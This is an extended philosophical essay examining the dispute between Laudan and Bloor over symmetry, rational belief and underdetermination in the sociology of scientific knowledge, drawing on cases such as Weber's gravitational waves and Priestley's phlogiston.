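Collins's best-known case shows how much these differences matter. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detector had picked up gravitational waves. Other physicists tried and failed to repeat the result, and by 1975 they agreed that his experiment had been flawed. Collins interviewed participants and found that they had been influenced by the honesty and reputation of the experimenters, the size of their laboratories and even their nationality. He argued that the physicists could not settle the matter by experiment alone. To know which detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector.

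Allan Franklin, who criticised this account, looked at the technical record. Weber had blamed the other groups' failures on their different signal-processing algorithm. But a few groups tried his type of algorithm and still found nothing, and Weber admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable. He granted that their scientific reasons were important but denied that they had been enough to settle the dispute.

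An inquirer who followed Bloor's reply would have to examine both the interviews and the failed repetitions before deciding what had persuaded the physicists. Collins's principle is too restrictive, because it discourages her from treating the absence of a detectable signal as one of the causes. Laudan's rule would make the interviews unnecessary if Franklin's evidence was sufficient, but Collins denied that it was.

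### The quarrel over uncaused beliefs

Laudan also accused Bloor of misdescribing the philosophers he opposed. As Laudan read *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, Bloor had sorted them into two groups. "Teleologists" think that rational beliefs have no causes and that only irrational ones need a causal explanation, while "empiricists" think that both have causes, but of different kinds. Laudan replied that no philosopher holds the view Bloor attributed to the teleologists. Many deny that rational beliefs have social causes, but good reasons can also be causes, so this does not make such beliefs uncaused "unless we are to imagine that sociology has a monopoly on causes".

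Bloor answered that he had instead described a style of explanation in which "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation", a passage Shahryari quotes. On this account, philosophers do explain rational beliefs, but they treat a belief's rationality as a sufficient explanation. He cited Lakatos, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle and Laudan's own statement about rational actions. Bloor thought it made no difference whether good reasons were called causes if finding them ended the search for social or psychological causes.

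Barnes's *Scientific Knowledge and Sociological Theory* (1974) may have encouraged Laudan's reading. In a passage that Shahryari quotes, Barnes objects to treating truth as an unproblematic baseline and other beliefs as "distortions in need of causal explanation". This seems to imply that his opponents think true beliefs need no causal explanation. But early in the same book Barnes says that his opponents exclude only explanations by bias or by interference with normal reasoning, and that other causal accounts of true beliefs remain possible.

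Laudan was right that philosophers do not regard rational beliefs as uncaused, and even the phrase "their own explanation" is unfair to some of them. Newton-Smith, for example, asks historians to show things about scientists' goals and reasoning that they could establish only through a good deal of research, not just by pronouncing a theory rational.

Bloor's main complaint still holds after this correction, however. The church historians in his later comparison did name divine inspiration as a cause of orthodox belief. But their explanations were lopsided, because they chose which causes to look for according to their verdict on the doctrine.

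### Which asymmetries each side needs

By the end of the 1981 exchange, Laudan and Bloor agreed that reasons can help to cause beliefs and that reasoned and unreasoned beliefs may have different causes. In 1990 the philosopher John Worrall tried to state exactly which asymmetries rationalists have to defend, and to do so better than Lakatos, Laudan and Newton-Smith had. He took the symmetry thesis to mean that an investigator should seek the same general type of explanation for a scientist's decision whether or not she thinks the decision correct. Shahryari counts him among the critics who argued that the investigator's verdict may properly affect the explanation. Bloor responded in the 1991 edition of his book by stressing that social factors are present in all science.

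Laudan's rule needs two asymmetries: reasons must be a distinct type of cause, and good reasons must be enough to explain a belief, so that an inquirer who finds them may stop looking for other causes. The argument from reasoning supports only the first. Laudan's three premises are compatible with a belief that results partly from reasons and partly from training, trust or ambition.

Bloor can allow reasons to be a distinct type of cause, provided that nobody uses them as grounds for ending the search for causes. But Robert Nola, another critic, argued in 1990 that reasons which cause beliefs raise a serious difficulty for the strong programme. He also objected that the programme cannot be used to judge whether any theory, including itself, is worth accepting. Bloor could reply that his tenets are for explaining beliefs and that judging beliefs is a separate task. That reply is reasonable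 as long as he does not use the tenets to tell readers which theories deserve support.

In *Rescuing reason* (2003), Nola added that supporters of the programme had overlooked an important way of explaining false, irrational and unsuccessful beliefs, and had therefore exaggerated their opposition to the philosophers. Laudan's treatment of the Ptolemaic astronomers supports this charge, at least for false beliefs.

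Freedman accepts that reasons are distinctive but not that inquiry should stop with them. She agrees with Bloor that all beliefs need causal explanations and that standards of reasoning have social origins, but she denies that symmetry follows. Table manners also have social origins, and they still influence the people who have learned them. In the same way, a community's standards of reasoning can be the decisive cause of one member's belief and play no part in another's. She thinks it made sense in the 1970s to stress what all beliefs have in common, because Lakatos and Laudan were stressing the opposite, but that this is no longer needed.

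Freedman's main example is a rape survivor whose religious community forbade drinking and flirting and held her responsible for the attack. Other survivors told her she was in no way to blame. She considered both views and accepted her community's, because it was the only rational explanation of the attack by the standards she shared with the community. Freedman argues that nobody can explain the woman's belief without mentioning that she judged it rational.

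This is convincing, but the judgement that matters is the woman's own. Anyone explaining her belief would have to cite that judgement, whether they shared the belief or found it mistaken and cruel. Freedman has therefore given a good reason to treat standards of reasoning as a special type of cause, but no reason for historians to choose which causes to look for based on their own verdicts. She also says that standards of reasoning are one factor among many and that explanations will usually include other social factors, which leaves sociologists with more to do than Laudan allowed.

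Iseda keeps the symmetry principle and uses it to ask about differences. He agrees that rationality and irrationality need the same type of explanation, since otherwise one could not compare them. But he argues that if one country had far less crime than its neighbours, sociologists would want to know why rather than insist that the country was nothing special. Likewise, scientists are unusually good at producing new phenomena and repeating them at will, and Iseda wants sociologists to look for the institutions that make this possible. He thinks the usual reading of the symmetry principle has kept them from doing so.

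In a 1984 paper, Bloor argued that "epistemic factors are really social factors", which amounts to the sociological model Laudan had asked for. Shahryari thinks this contradicts Bloor's earlier charge that rationalists use two types of cause, reasons for rational beliefs and social causes for the rest. If reasons are themselves social, rationalists have used only one type of cause, and their histories are already symmetrical.

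The philosopher Finn Collin replied that Bloor never accepted the division and objected only to his opponents' belief in it. Shahryari answers by quoting passages in which Bloor calls the rationalists' explanations asymmetrical and accuses them of letting prior evaluations shape their account of causes. On Collin's reading, historians could keep writing as before and only describe their work differently, whereas Bloor wanted them to write different histories.

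Shahryari suggests that Bloor could escape the contradiction by saying that social factors are only part of what a reason is. Every explanation would then include something social, and reasons would still be a distinct type. Bloor would have to say what else a reason consists of and give up the claim that epistemic factors are nothing but social ones.

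## What counts as a rational belief

Laudan's argument against rational symmetry depends on what he meant by "rational", which changed between his 1977 book and his 1981 paper. In the book, he measured the rationality of accepting a theory by the problems it had solved. In the paper, he called a belief rational if the person who holds it "can give reasons for it" and can show that the reasons "were antecedent to the adoption of the belief". The two tests can give different results. A chemist of the 1790s who reasoned her way to the phlogiston theory after its rival had solved more problems would pass the 1981 test but fail the 1977 one.

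The later test doesn't depend on whether the reasons were good. This suited Laudan's purpose, because people who disagree about what good reasoning is might still agree on whether someone had reasoned at all.

Taken literally, the wording includes cases that Laudan must have wanted to exclude. A juror may hear all the evidence against a defendant and still decide that he is guilty because she dislikes his accent. Her reasons came before her belief but did not produce it. The wording also excludes people who reasoned well but cannot show it, such as a mathematician who has forgotten how she proved a theorem. Laudan wrote of beliefs that result from reflection, so he probably meant reasoned beliefs, which a person holds because of reasons she already had. A historian with access to her letters could show those reasons on her behalf.

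### The charge that the word changes meaning

Bloor accused Laudan of changing the sense of "rational" in the middle of his argument. Feher (1996), in *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case*, quotes Bloor as saying that Laudan's notion of rationality "begins as a descriptive concept, but finishes as an evaluative one". Bloor adds that it also changes from a property of an individual to that of a group.

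Laudan's definition mentions reasons, but by the end of the argument he is writing about beliefs caused by good reasons. Adding "good" turns a description into an evaluation. The change is easy to miss. Benda, who follows both papers page by page, gives the definition in Czech with "good reasons", although the sentence Feher quotes has only "reasons".

Laudan shifts from the individual to the group when he says that scientific rationality is "constantly evolving", and when he imagines a sociology that would explain why some cultures count certain things as good reasons. Standards that evolve over centuries belong to a community, but a person can deliberate without meeting them. For example, someone who works out a theory of gravity alone has reasoned, perhaps for years, even if no physicist would accept the standards he used.

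If Laudan keeps to the descriptive sense of "rational", he can still show that reasoned and unreasoned beliefs have different causes. But the arationality assumption is about a belief's rational merits, and a belief can result from long reflection without having any. Bloor's charge therefore weakens Laudan's argument against symmetry less than it weakens the 1977 assumption. To get from that argument to the assumption, Laudan would have to explain why sociologists should treat beliefs held for good reasons differently from beliefs held for bad ones.

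### Seven planets and seven virtues

Feher argues that Laudan cannot do this. She takes Newton-Smith's example of an astronomer who inferred that there are seven planets from the fact that there are seven virtues, and considers what Laudan could say about the astronomer.

Feher says that if Laudan calls the belief rational because the astronomer had a reason for it, he will have to call almost every belief rational. Members of tribal societies back up their beliefs with myths, alchemists cited a body of ancient mystical writings called the Corpus Hermeticum, and creationists cite the Bible. Since she doubts that anyone believes anything for no reason, she concludes that sociologists would have no beliefs left to explain.

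Laudan could instead say that a fact about virtues is no reason to believe anything about planets, and so call the belief irrational. But he would then be distinguishing between giving a reason for a belief and justifying it, which his definition does not do. Feher, following Newton-Smith, points out that a reason may explain a belief without justifying it. The astronomer believed in seven planets because he believed in seven virtues, so his reasoning explains the belief without reference to his place in society. This again leaves sociologists nothing to explain. Bloor's principle is that the same type of cause explains both rational and irrational beliefs, and Laudan ends up with what Feher calls a strange mirror image of it, in which reasons explain both.

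The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Feher ignores Laudan's condition that the reasons come before the belief. Creationists can cite the Bible, but that does not show they became creationists by studying it. Many presumably grew up with the belief and learned the arguments later, so their belief is not rational by Laudan's definition. Feher could answer that a child who believes her parents already has a reason, namely that they said so. But Laudan's definition was meant to pick out beliefs that come from reflection, and a small child who repeats what she has heard has not reflected on it.

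The second half is harder to answer. Laudan had defended his rule by saying that a belief with a sufficient explanation does not need a social one. If the astronomer's bad reason explains his belief as fully as a good reason would, then by the same defence his belief does not need a social explanation either. Laudan could reply that a bad reason leaves something unexplained, namely why the astronomer took it for a good one.

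Newton-Smith thinks we explain many beliefs by setting out the believer's own justification, as people might explain why they believe Pythagoras's theorem by going through a proof. He gives the example of the astronomer, whose justification looks absurd until we take his beliefs about God into account. In Newton-Smith's view, a believer follows "the dictates of reason" if his reasons, together with his experiences and other beliefs, make it better to accept the belief than to reject it or suspend judgement.

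Newton-Smith calls this notion of a reason contextual but not subjective. The astronomer does not have a reason merely because he says he has one. Even given everything else he believed, the number of virtues might not have supported his conclusion.

In Newton-Smith's other example, a slave owner fails the test. He defends slavery by claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people. His evidence is much weaker than he would demand before agreeing that one breed of horse is less intelligent than another, and the claim conflicts with his religious belief that God created everyone equal in potential. So his reasons do not support the belief even by his own standards. Newton-Smith suggests that he holds it partly because it serves his interests as an owner of cheap labour, though the slave owner would no doubt reject this explanation.

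This offers Laudan a way out of much of the dilemma. Both men give reasons, but only the astronomer's belief counts as rational, so the slave owner's is left to be explained by interests. Iseda quotes Alan Gross, who studied the rhetoric of scientists, asking for a definition of rationality that is "not vacuous" and also allows for different patterns of inference in other cultures. Newton-Smith's test nearly meets both demands. Feher acknowledges that Newton-Smith distinguishes what was justified for the believer from what is justified for us, and she complains that Laudan's phrase "giving reasons" conflates the two.

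### Kepler, Galileo and the tides

Feher also objects that a belief's rational standing can change long after people have stopped holding it. Kepler explained the tides by an attraction from the moon. Galileo rejected this as an irrational idea like those in Hermetic magic, and preferred his own theory that the earth's movements cause the tides. Today we accept that the moon attracts the sea, and we think Galileo had bad reasons for his theory.

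If historians should explain rational beliefs by reasons and irrational ones by social causes, a historian who shared Galileo's opinion would have looked for social causes behind Kepler's theory and for reasons behind Galileo's. A historian today would do the opposite. Yet what caused the two men's beliefs has not changed since they died. Feher concludes that beliefs of both kinds will sooner or later receive both types of explanation, as Bloor's principle would lead one to expect.

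That conclusion is too strong. Two historians can explain Kepler's belief differently without both being right, and if his reasons produced it, the historian who attributed it to social causes was mistaken. The example does show that historians should not use today's judgment of a belief to decide what kind of cause to look for. Laudan could agree, since he had said that whether it is rational to accept a theory depends on the evidence and arguments available at the time. By that standard, whether Kepler's belief was rational does not change when later physicists change their minds.

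Laudan's advice to judge theories by the best method of the period does not settle whether Kepler or Galileo was using that method. The two were contemporaries, and both were Copernicans and able mathematicians, but they disagreed about whether an influence reaching from the moon to the sea was a respectable idea or an occult one. A historian who takes the standard from the period still has to decide which of them represented it.

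Newton-Smith's test avoids this difficulty because it starts from what each man already believed, and both may pass it. So Bloor's complaint about individuals and groups is substantive. The same belief can be rational for the person who holds it and irrational by the standards of the community, and then Laudan's rule applies differently depending on which sense he meant.

Newton-Smith calls a belief scientifically rational if it also meets the standard of the group, meaning that the believer followed the dictates of reason and reasoned in a way that was respectable by the scientific methods of the day. The astronomer who counted virtues may have been rational without being scientifically rational. Newton-Smith says, explicitly against Lakatos and Laudan, that a belief does not need a sociological or psychological explanation just because it falls short of this standard.

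### Deliberative and nondeliberative belief

Laudan's 1982 reply to Bloor, "More on Bloor", is only four pages long. According to Feher, Laudan's 1996 appendix equates rational belief with "deliberative" belief and irrational belief with "nondeliberative" belief.

This removes much of the ambiguity Bloor complained of, because whether an individual deliberated is a matter of fact. If Laudan keeps to these terms, his argument against rational symmetry does not depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a reason good. The tides example is not a problem either, since no later discovery can change the fact that Kepler deliberated.

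But a belief reached through deliberation is not always rational by the standard Laudan used elsewhere. He had said it was irrational to accept Lysenko's theories for the sake of a career. A Soviet biologist might think hard about her prospects, decide that she would be safer as a believer, and read only Lysenko's followers until she believed them. She would have deliberated a good deal, so to count her belief as irrational, Laudan has to add that the deliberation must be about whether the theory is sound, not about whether believing it benefits the believer.

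There are also sensible beliefs that involve no deliberation. A physicist does not usually reflect before believing that a dial reads 4.2. If nondeliberative beliefs are irrational, science rests on many irrational beliefs, and under the 1977 rule sociologists could explain every one of them. Laudan would have done better to drop the word "rational" from this argument and say only that deliberative and nondeliberative beliefs have different causes.

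### Whether any standard is independent of context

To apply Newton-Smith's test, one must decide whether a person's reasons really supported her belief. In a 1982 paper, Barnes and Bloor denied that this "really" adds anything. In the central passage, which Kusch quotes in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, they write that the relativist sees no sense in calling some standards or beliefs "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such", and thinks there are no "context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality".

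Kusch, who defends them, separates this claim about what rationality is from the tenets of impartiality and symmetry, which are only rules for how sociologists should work.

Kusch discusses an argument for relativism that helps show what the dispute is about. Paul Boghossian sets it out in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) to refute it. Suppose we meet people whose basic standards of evidence differ from ours. We ought to be able to justify keeping our own standards, but we could do so only by using those standards, which forbid circular arguments. So we cannot have a justified belief that ours are better. But if there were a fact about which standards are better, we could reach a justified belief about it. The relativist concludes that there is no such fact.

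Boghossian replies that people do not have to justify their standards every time they come across different ones. They are entitled to use the standards they already have until something impressive enough gives them a reason to doubt those standards. He also questions whether we often meet people whose basic standards differ from ours. The usual example is Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who accepted claims about the heavens on the authority of the Bible, whereas Galileo did not. Boghossian points out that Bellarmine also used his eyes to see that the moon was half full, so he can hardly have thought that observation was irrelevant to the heavens. It is more charitable to suppose that he thought he had evidence that the Bible was the word of the Creator. In that case he shared Galileo's basic standards but disagreed with him about what that evidence showed.

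Newton-Smith's astronomer fits the same pattern. He used the same logic as we do, but he believed something about God that made the number of virtues relevant to the number of planets. Anyone who shared that belief might reasonably have accepted his inference. If most strange inferences are like this, historians can ask whether a person's reasons supported her belief without first choosing between the standards of two cultures.

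Kusch argues that Boghossian's objections do not directly threaten the Edinburgh position, because Boghossian attacks a different one. One difference is that Bloor, drawing on Wittgenstein, holds that the past uses of a rule never settle what it requires in a new case. People extend the rule by comparing the new case with earlier ones, and they negotiate until they reach a consensus that may not last. So even if Bellarmine and Galileo both accepted that one should trust observation, they could still ask whether looking through a telescope counted as observing.

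This is a serious point about telescopes in 1610, when few people had looked through one. It is much weaker for familiar cases, like seeing with the naked eye that the moon is half full, where there was nothing to negotiate. It also doesn't show that all extensions of a rule are equally good, since people who wondered about the telescope could point it at a distant tower, then walk over and check.

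Newton-Smith also objected to earlier statements of the Edinburgh view. He asked why its supporters spend hours arguing instead of offering bribes if there is no real difference between rational argument and propaganda. He reports their answer that the rhetoric of argument happens to be the best way to persuade academics. That answer is consistent, but it gives academics no reason to think that the strong programme is better supported than its rivals. Newton-Smith thinks its supporters need such a reason because they present their work as science.

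The philosopher Tim Lewens replied in 2005 that being rational differs from being locally accepted as rational. He thinks the Edinburgh argument against this distinction relies on a kind of internalism, roughly the view that a believer must be able to recognise whatever makes her belief rational. The argument that Boghossian attacks relies on a similar assumption in its last step, which infers that something is not a fact because we cannot justify it. Lewens prefers an externalist account, on which a belief's rationality can depend on things the believer does not know, such as whether her method tends to produce true beliefs.

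Suppose one village forecasts the weather from clouds and another from tea leaves. The people in each village approve of their own method and use it to judge the other's. Neither village may be able to convince the other, but one still gets the weather right more often.

Lewens nevertheless accepted all four tenets of the strong programme, and even strong forms of the symmetry principle. He also allowed that the appropriate standards may differ between periods and communities. His reply therefore gives Laudan only limited help. It supports the claim that some accepted methods are bad, but a method's reliability does not explain why someone uses it unless that reliability influenced her. A villager may use a reliable method of forecasting from clouds only because her grandmother did. Newton-Smith warned against treating rationality as an "invisible hand" that guides scientists' decisions without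 their noticing it. Laudan could not easily adopt Lewens's account in any case, because his own 1981 definition requires believers to be able to give their reasons.

Benda thinks Laudan and Bloor could never have settled this by argument. In his account, Laudan's rationality is universal, absolute, evaluative and independent of social factors, while Bloor's is local, relative, descriptive and inseparable from them. He calls the two concepts incommensurable because one cannot translate either into the other, and he compares the two men to opponents at one board, one playing chess and the other draughts.

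This seems exaggerated. When one engineer says a bridge is safe and another says it is not, their descriptions exclude each other, but they still disagree about the same bridge. The contrast also fits Laudan's 1981 paper badly. He admitted there that he had no universal criteria of rationality, and his definition, at least as Feher quotes it, does not involve evaluating anyone's reasons.

### The definition that serves Laudan best

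Laudan had two aims, and no single definition of rational belief is best for both. To argue against rational symmetry, he only needs to distinguish reasoned beliefs from unreasoned ones. He can leave open whether any standard of reasoning is valid everywhere because, as Freedman argues, even purely local standards can lead someone to adopt a belief. This argument would be no weaker if Barnes and Bloor were right about rationality.

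The arationality assumption needs more, because it refers to a belief's merits. Laudan's best choice here is the test that Newton-Smith proposed. A belief would count as rational if the person held it because of her reasons, and if those reasons supported it given her experience and her other beliefs. The astronomer who counted the virtues would pass, and so perhaps would both Kepler and Galileo. The slave owner and the juror who disliked the defendant's accent would fail. Later discoveries would not change these verdicts, and historians could reach them without sharing the person's beliefs.

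To adopt this test, Laudan would have to give up part of his 1977 statement about irrational actions. He would also have to defend the claim that reasons can support a belief whether or not the local community says so, a claim Barnes and Bloor would attack.

The test also allows sociologists to explain some of the beliefs on which a rational belief rests. The astronomer reasoned from the belief that God had made the heavens and human beings to match. If he had reasons for that belief too, the historian can examine those. But he may have picked it up from sermons as a boy and never thought about it, which would make it arational by Laudan's own account. Sociologists could then explain the belief about God on which the astronomer's whole argument rested, but Laudan's rule would still bar them from explaining why he believed in seven planets.

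## Whether good reasons leave anything for sociology to explain

Even when a scientist has reasoned carefully to a belief supported by reasons she already had, a sociologist can ask why she accepted this theory if the same evidence would have supported another. The question relies on underdetermination, the claim that the evidence never leaves only one acceptable theory. For example, five readings on a graph may lie on a straight line, but countless wavy curves also pass through them and give different values for the sixth.

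According to Benda, Laudan's 1981 paper attributes to Bloor the argument that social factors must decide between rival theories because the evidence never favours one theory alone. Laudan answered that rational considerations might decide instead. On his account, scientists have a good reason to prefer a simpler theory because it is easier to test and assess, and they would choose it whatever their class or career.

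Laudan's answer blocks the inference, because social factors need not settle a choice that the evidence leaves open. But his answer doesn't explain what settled the choice in any particular case.

### Three claims about evidence

*Demystifying Underdetermination* (Laudan, 1990) separates several claims that are all called "underdetermination". The weakest is that any finite body of evidence can be deduced from indefinitely many conflicting theories. Laudan accepts this, and thinks it shows only that observations cannot prove a theory true.

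Scientists also use rules that go beyond deduction, such as a preference for theories that have passed varied tests. Laudan uses the term "nonuniqueness" for the claim that, under these rules, every well-supported theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. He considers this an open question. The much stronger egalitarian thesis holds that the evidence supports every theory as well as any of its rivals. If that were true, believing that the earth is flat would be as reasonable as believing that it is a slightly flattened globe.

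Laudan traces the egalitarian thesis to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who says there are brick houses on Elm Street, and finds none there, can use "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street or claim to be hallucinating. A more serious option, Duhem's, is to give up background assumptions instead of the theory. Laudan replies that this only makes the theory consistent with what people observed. It also gives up everything else those assumptions helped to explain, along with the support that came from explaining it.

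Laudan's counterexample is the eighteenth-century dispute over the shape of the earth. Newton's theory predicted a bulge at the equator, while the followers of Descartes expected the earth to be longer from pole to pole. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take measurements. The scientists who assembled the results mostly sympathised with the Cartesian side, yet they agreed with everyone else that the earth bulges at the equator. Laudan suggests they were following a rule: if two theories make conflicting predictions that can be tested without assuming either theory, accept the theory that predicts correctly.

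This is a good case against the egalitarian thesis because the evidence and the rule together required a particular choice, and the people who made it had hoped for a different result. But Laudan says the choice was determined "for anyone who accepted the rule(s) in question", and he doesn't explain why both sides accepted the rule, so Bloor could ask why they did.

### From logic to causes

Laudan also objects that underdetermination concerns the logical relations between statements, whereas sociologists want to know what causes people to believe them. Mary Hesse had called it "only a short step" from underdetermination to the suggestion that scientists' further criteria are "explicable by social rather than logical factors". Laudan complains that she treats everything as "either deductive logic or sociology". Even if the evidence leaves a choice open, it doesn't follow that social forces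 determined the choice.

Laudan is right, but the point applies to his own rule too. As Newton-Smith insisted, a theory's merits explain a belief only if they persuaded the believer. Laudan has some evidence of this for the earth's shape, since he reports that contemporaries regarded the measurements as decisive.

Laudan also criticised a 1982 passage in which Bloor observed that scientists sometimes change their beliefs without new evidence, and sometimes keep them despite evidence that doesn't fit. Bloor concluded that the stability of a system of belief "is the prerogative of its users". Laudan compared this to reasoning about gallstones. Surgery is not always necessary to cure them and does not always succeed, but it doesn't follow that surgery is never the right treatment.

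The comparison succeeds against the sentence as Bloor wrote it, but less clearly against his considered view, because in another paper that year he denied that just any supposed law would work in any circumstances. Shahryari thinks Laudan misjudged Bloor. On Shahryari's reading, Bloor neither separates beliefs from evidence nor thinks that underdetermination alone proves that social causes are present. Bloor argues separately that the standards by which scientists judge evidence are social.

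Later philosophers have disagreed about what is wrong with the argument from underdetermination. In *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"*, Samir Okasha (2000) argued that Laudan's and J. R. Brown's attempts to refute it both fail. He still rejected the argument, because nobody has shown that the version of underdetermination it needs is true. *Underdetermination and the explanation of theory-acceptance*, a reply to Okasha, called his objection too weak and defended the other objection, which questions the step from underdetermination to a sociological explanation.

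Even if nonuniqueness is true, it may leave sociologists little to explain. Scientists cannot choose a rival theory that nobody has thought of, so the mere possibility of one does not leave them undecided. Where an equally good rival was available at the time, Laudan's rule already lets sociologists explain the choice.

### What counts as simple or successful

Benda recounts that Bloor, in his 1981 reply, agreed that scientists appeal to simplicity when the evidence leaves them undecided. But simplicity can be defined in many ways, and Bloor wanted to know why scientists in a given situation preferred one definition over the others. His argument does not depend on the egalitarian thesis.

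The difficulty appears when the five points on the graph lie close to a straight line but not quite on it. One physicist may find it simplest to keep the line and attribute the deviations to the instrument. Another may prefer a gentle curve that fits the readings without assuming any error. Both value simplicity, so simplicity alone does not explain why they disagree.

Bloor had made the same point about practical success in the argument over pragmatic symmetry, and in 1982 he and Barnes extended it to evidence. In a passage that Shahryari quotes, they wrote that one thing is "only evidence for something else when set in the context of assumptions". For instance, a shell on a mountaintop is evidence of an ancient sea only to someone who assumes that it once belonged to a sea creature.

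By 1990 Laudan had conceded part of this. He called simplicity a hazy notion, since what one person finds simple another finds complicated, and said that most students of scientific method avoid relying on it. He proposed firmer rules, under which scientists should prefer theories that are internally consistent, that correctly predict something surprising, and that have survived tests on different kinds of phenomena. Descartes's theory of light broke the first rule because it held that light arrives instantly and also that it travels faster in denser materials.

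These rules leave less room for interpretation, but they can still conflict. One theory may have made a single astonishing prediction, while its rival has passed many unsurprising tests in different fields. Scientists must then decide how much weight to give each achievement. Laudan's example of the earth's shape avoids this problem because it involves only one rule.

Bloor is right that such decisions need explaining, but the explanation need not be social. Chemists might have preferred one kind of simplicity because theories that were simple in that way had worked well before, and that is a reason. One can then ask why they expected the past to be a guide, and so on. If the answers eventually lead to a habit that the chemists picked up in training and never examined, Laudan's rule lets a sociologist explain the habit. Laudan and Bloor disagree here about whether she should look for such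 a habit when the chemists' immediate reasons were good.

### Priestley, Lavoisier and phlogiston

In his 1984 conference paper, *Rationalism, Supernaturalism, and the Sociology of Knowledge*, Bloor tested the rationalists on the case of the English chemist Joseph Priestley. Priestley believed that burning bodies give off phlogiston, while his French rival, Antoine Lavoisier, held that they combine with oxygen. Bloor asked whether Priestley was irrational to still defend phlogiston in 1796, when nearly all chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory.

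Lakatos's original theory seems to imply that he was. It allowed scientists on both sides of a dispute to protect their theories from awkward results as long as their research programmes kept predicting new facts, even if some predictions failed. A programme was degenerating once its new facts came only from chance or its rivals' discoveries. Rational scientists would then switch to a progressing programme if there was one.

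Critics asked exactly when scientists had to switch programmes. According to Bloor, Lakatos could not say, so he changed his account of rationality. Scientists could now rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, provided they were honest with themselves about its problems. Alan Musgrave, a follower of Lakatos who studied the chemical revolution, found that the new account fitted Priestley "like a glove" and that Priestley "was always perfectly rational".

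Bloor sees this as a retreat. On the first account, the rules determined which theory chemists should choose, so they could help explain why chemists chose it. But honesty is compatible with either theory, so if Priestley and Lavoisier were both honest, their honesty cannot explain why one kept phlogiston and the other gave it up.

Some rationalists tried to rescue the account by distinguishing the individual from the community. Each chemist might do best to leave a failing programme, but chemistry as a whole benefits if a few keep working on it in case the majority is wrong. Bloor replies that this only replaces the unanswerable question of when a chemist should give up a theory with the equally unanswerable one of how many chemists should keep it. If one defender was too few, the near-unanimous move to oxygen was a mistake.

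Laudan judged theories by the problems they had solved, so the trouble with Lakatos's account does not apply directly to his. By Laudan's measure, Priestley was probably wrong to accept phlogiston in 1796, which would allow a sociologist to explain his loyalty to it but not Lavoisier's belief in oxygen. But Laudan's measure has a similar weakness, because it also depends on how much weight each problem deserves.

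Bloor explained Priestley's choice by the weight Priestley gave to different considerations. Priestley said he could see the attractions of Lavoisier's theory, but other things counted for more with him. Scientists differ in how much they value successful prediction, boldness, unity, simplicity, usefulness and being able to picture what a theory describes. Bloor thinks any such weight needs explaining, whether it is high or low. Someone who gave prediction no weight would see nothing special in a theory proposed before the facts it explains were known.

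He compares reasoning from experience to eating. Hunger is natural, but biology alone can't explain a society's feasts and fasts. Likewise, everyone learns from experience, but each culture supplies its own expectations and conventions about what to do with the results.

Bloor also thinks that rationalists notice vested interests on only one side. When one scientist stands to lose by the fall of a theory, another usually stands to gain. Rationalists may explain Priestley's resistance by his interest in the survival of phlogiston, since his reputation was tied to it. But Bloor cites the historian C. Perrin for evidence that Lavoisier was a skilled operator in the "nasty micro-politics of French science".

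This is a fair warning against explaining only the loser by his interests, but it does not show that interests decided the matter. Lavoisier may have been ambitious and still have accepted the oxygen theory because of his experiments. To show that ambition made a difference, a historian would need more, such as chemists who shared his evidence but not his ambitions and judged the theory differently.

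### If both sides were rational

Musgrave's verdict on Priestley brings rationalists close to one of two limiting cases that Bloor describes. According to Bloor, rationalists usually explain one party to a dispute by its reasons and the other by social influence. If they decide that both parties were irrational, they leave the whole dispute for sociologists to explain. If they decide that both were rational, then rationality cannot explain why the parties disagreed, and some other factor must have led them in different directions.

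A rationalist can answer that people reason from different starting points. Two doctors may examine the same patient and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them has seen the blood test. Both have reasoned well, and the difference in their evidence explains why they disagree.

Differences in starting assumptions can also lead people with the same evidence to disagree rationally. Suppose an experimental result is four times as likely if the oxygen theory is true as if the phlogiston theory is true. By Bayes's rule, a chemist who sees the result should multiply his odds in favour of oxygen by four. One who began with even odds will now favour oxygen by four to one. Another who began at twelve to one against will still be at three to one against, though he has responded to the result just as correctly.

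Laudan makes the related point that if two theories start with different probabilities and both entail the same evidence, their probabilities will still differ after that evidence is taken into account. He uses this to show that fitting the same facts does not make theories equally credible. It also answers part of Bloor's argument, because it shows how rational people can disagree even when nothing has interfered with their reasoning.

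But it leaves the starting odds unexplained. Bloor had already said that people inherit some of these from their culture. If the chemist who began at twelve to one against oxygen had good grounds, such as years of experiments that phlogiston seemed to explain, a historian can explain his odds by that earlier evidence. If he had merely absorbed them from his teachers, Laudan's rule allows a sociologist to explain them. The limiting case therefore shows that calling both sides rational explains little, but it does not prove that a social cause must lie behind every disagreement between rational people.

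Musgrave accepted a version of this himself. Bloor notes that Musgrave allowed for more than one criterion for a good theory, so two scientists with different priorities might choose different theories and both be rational. Bloor thinks the difference in priorities then needs explaining.

Bloor's argument also applies to interests. If Priestley and Lavoisier both had reputations at stake, the general fact that scientists care about their reputations cannot explain why they disagreed. Bloor would answer that the two had opposing interests, which is a good answer, but a rationalist can say the same about their reasons. In either case, some particular difference between the people involved explains the disagreement.

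### Whether reasons are social

Laudan concluded from the argument about underdetermination that Bloor treated everything as social. According to Benda, Laudan read Bloor as thinking that because science is a social activity, sociologists could explain it completely on their own. Bloor denied holding this view and pointed to the non-social causes that his first tenet allows. But Laudan found it quite conceivable that someone could fully explain scientific beliefs without sociology, and Bloor did not.

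Bloor's views on reasons were less moderate. He called epistemic factors social in his 1984 paper "The Sociology of Reasons", which appeared in the collection that Brown edited. He was replying to McMullin, and he rejected McMullin's division between epistemic and non-epistemic factors. As Shahryari quotes him, nobody can understand reasons without seeing how they depend on "patterns of training, conventions of use, and the precise historical circumstances" in which people use them. Bloor held that there is nothing else behind our reasoning that its steps could match.

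Training and convention plausibly shape what a mathematician accepts as a proof. A student learns what a proof is by working through examples and having a teacher correct her, and mathematicians in another century might have asked her for more detail. But her reason for accepting a theorem need not consist entirely of training and convention. She also had to learn to speak before she could report a thunderstorm, and the storm is still part of why she reports it.

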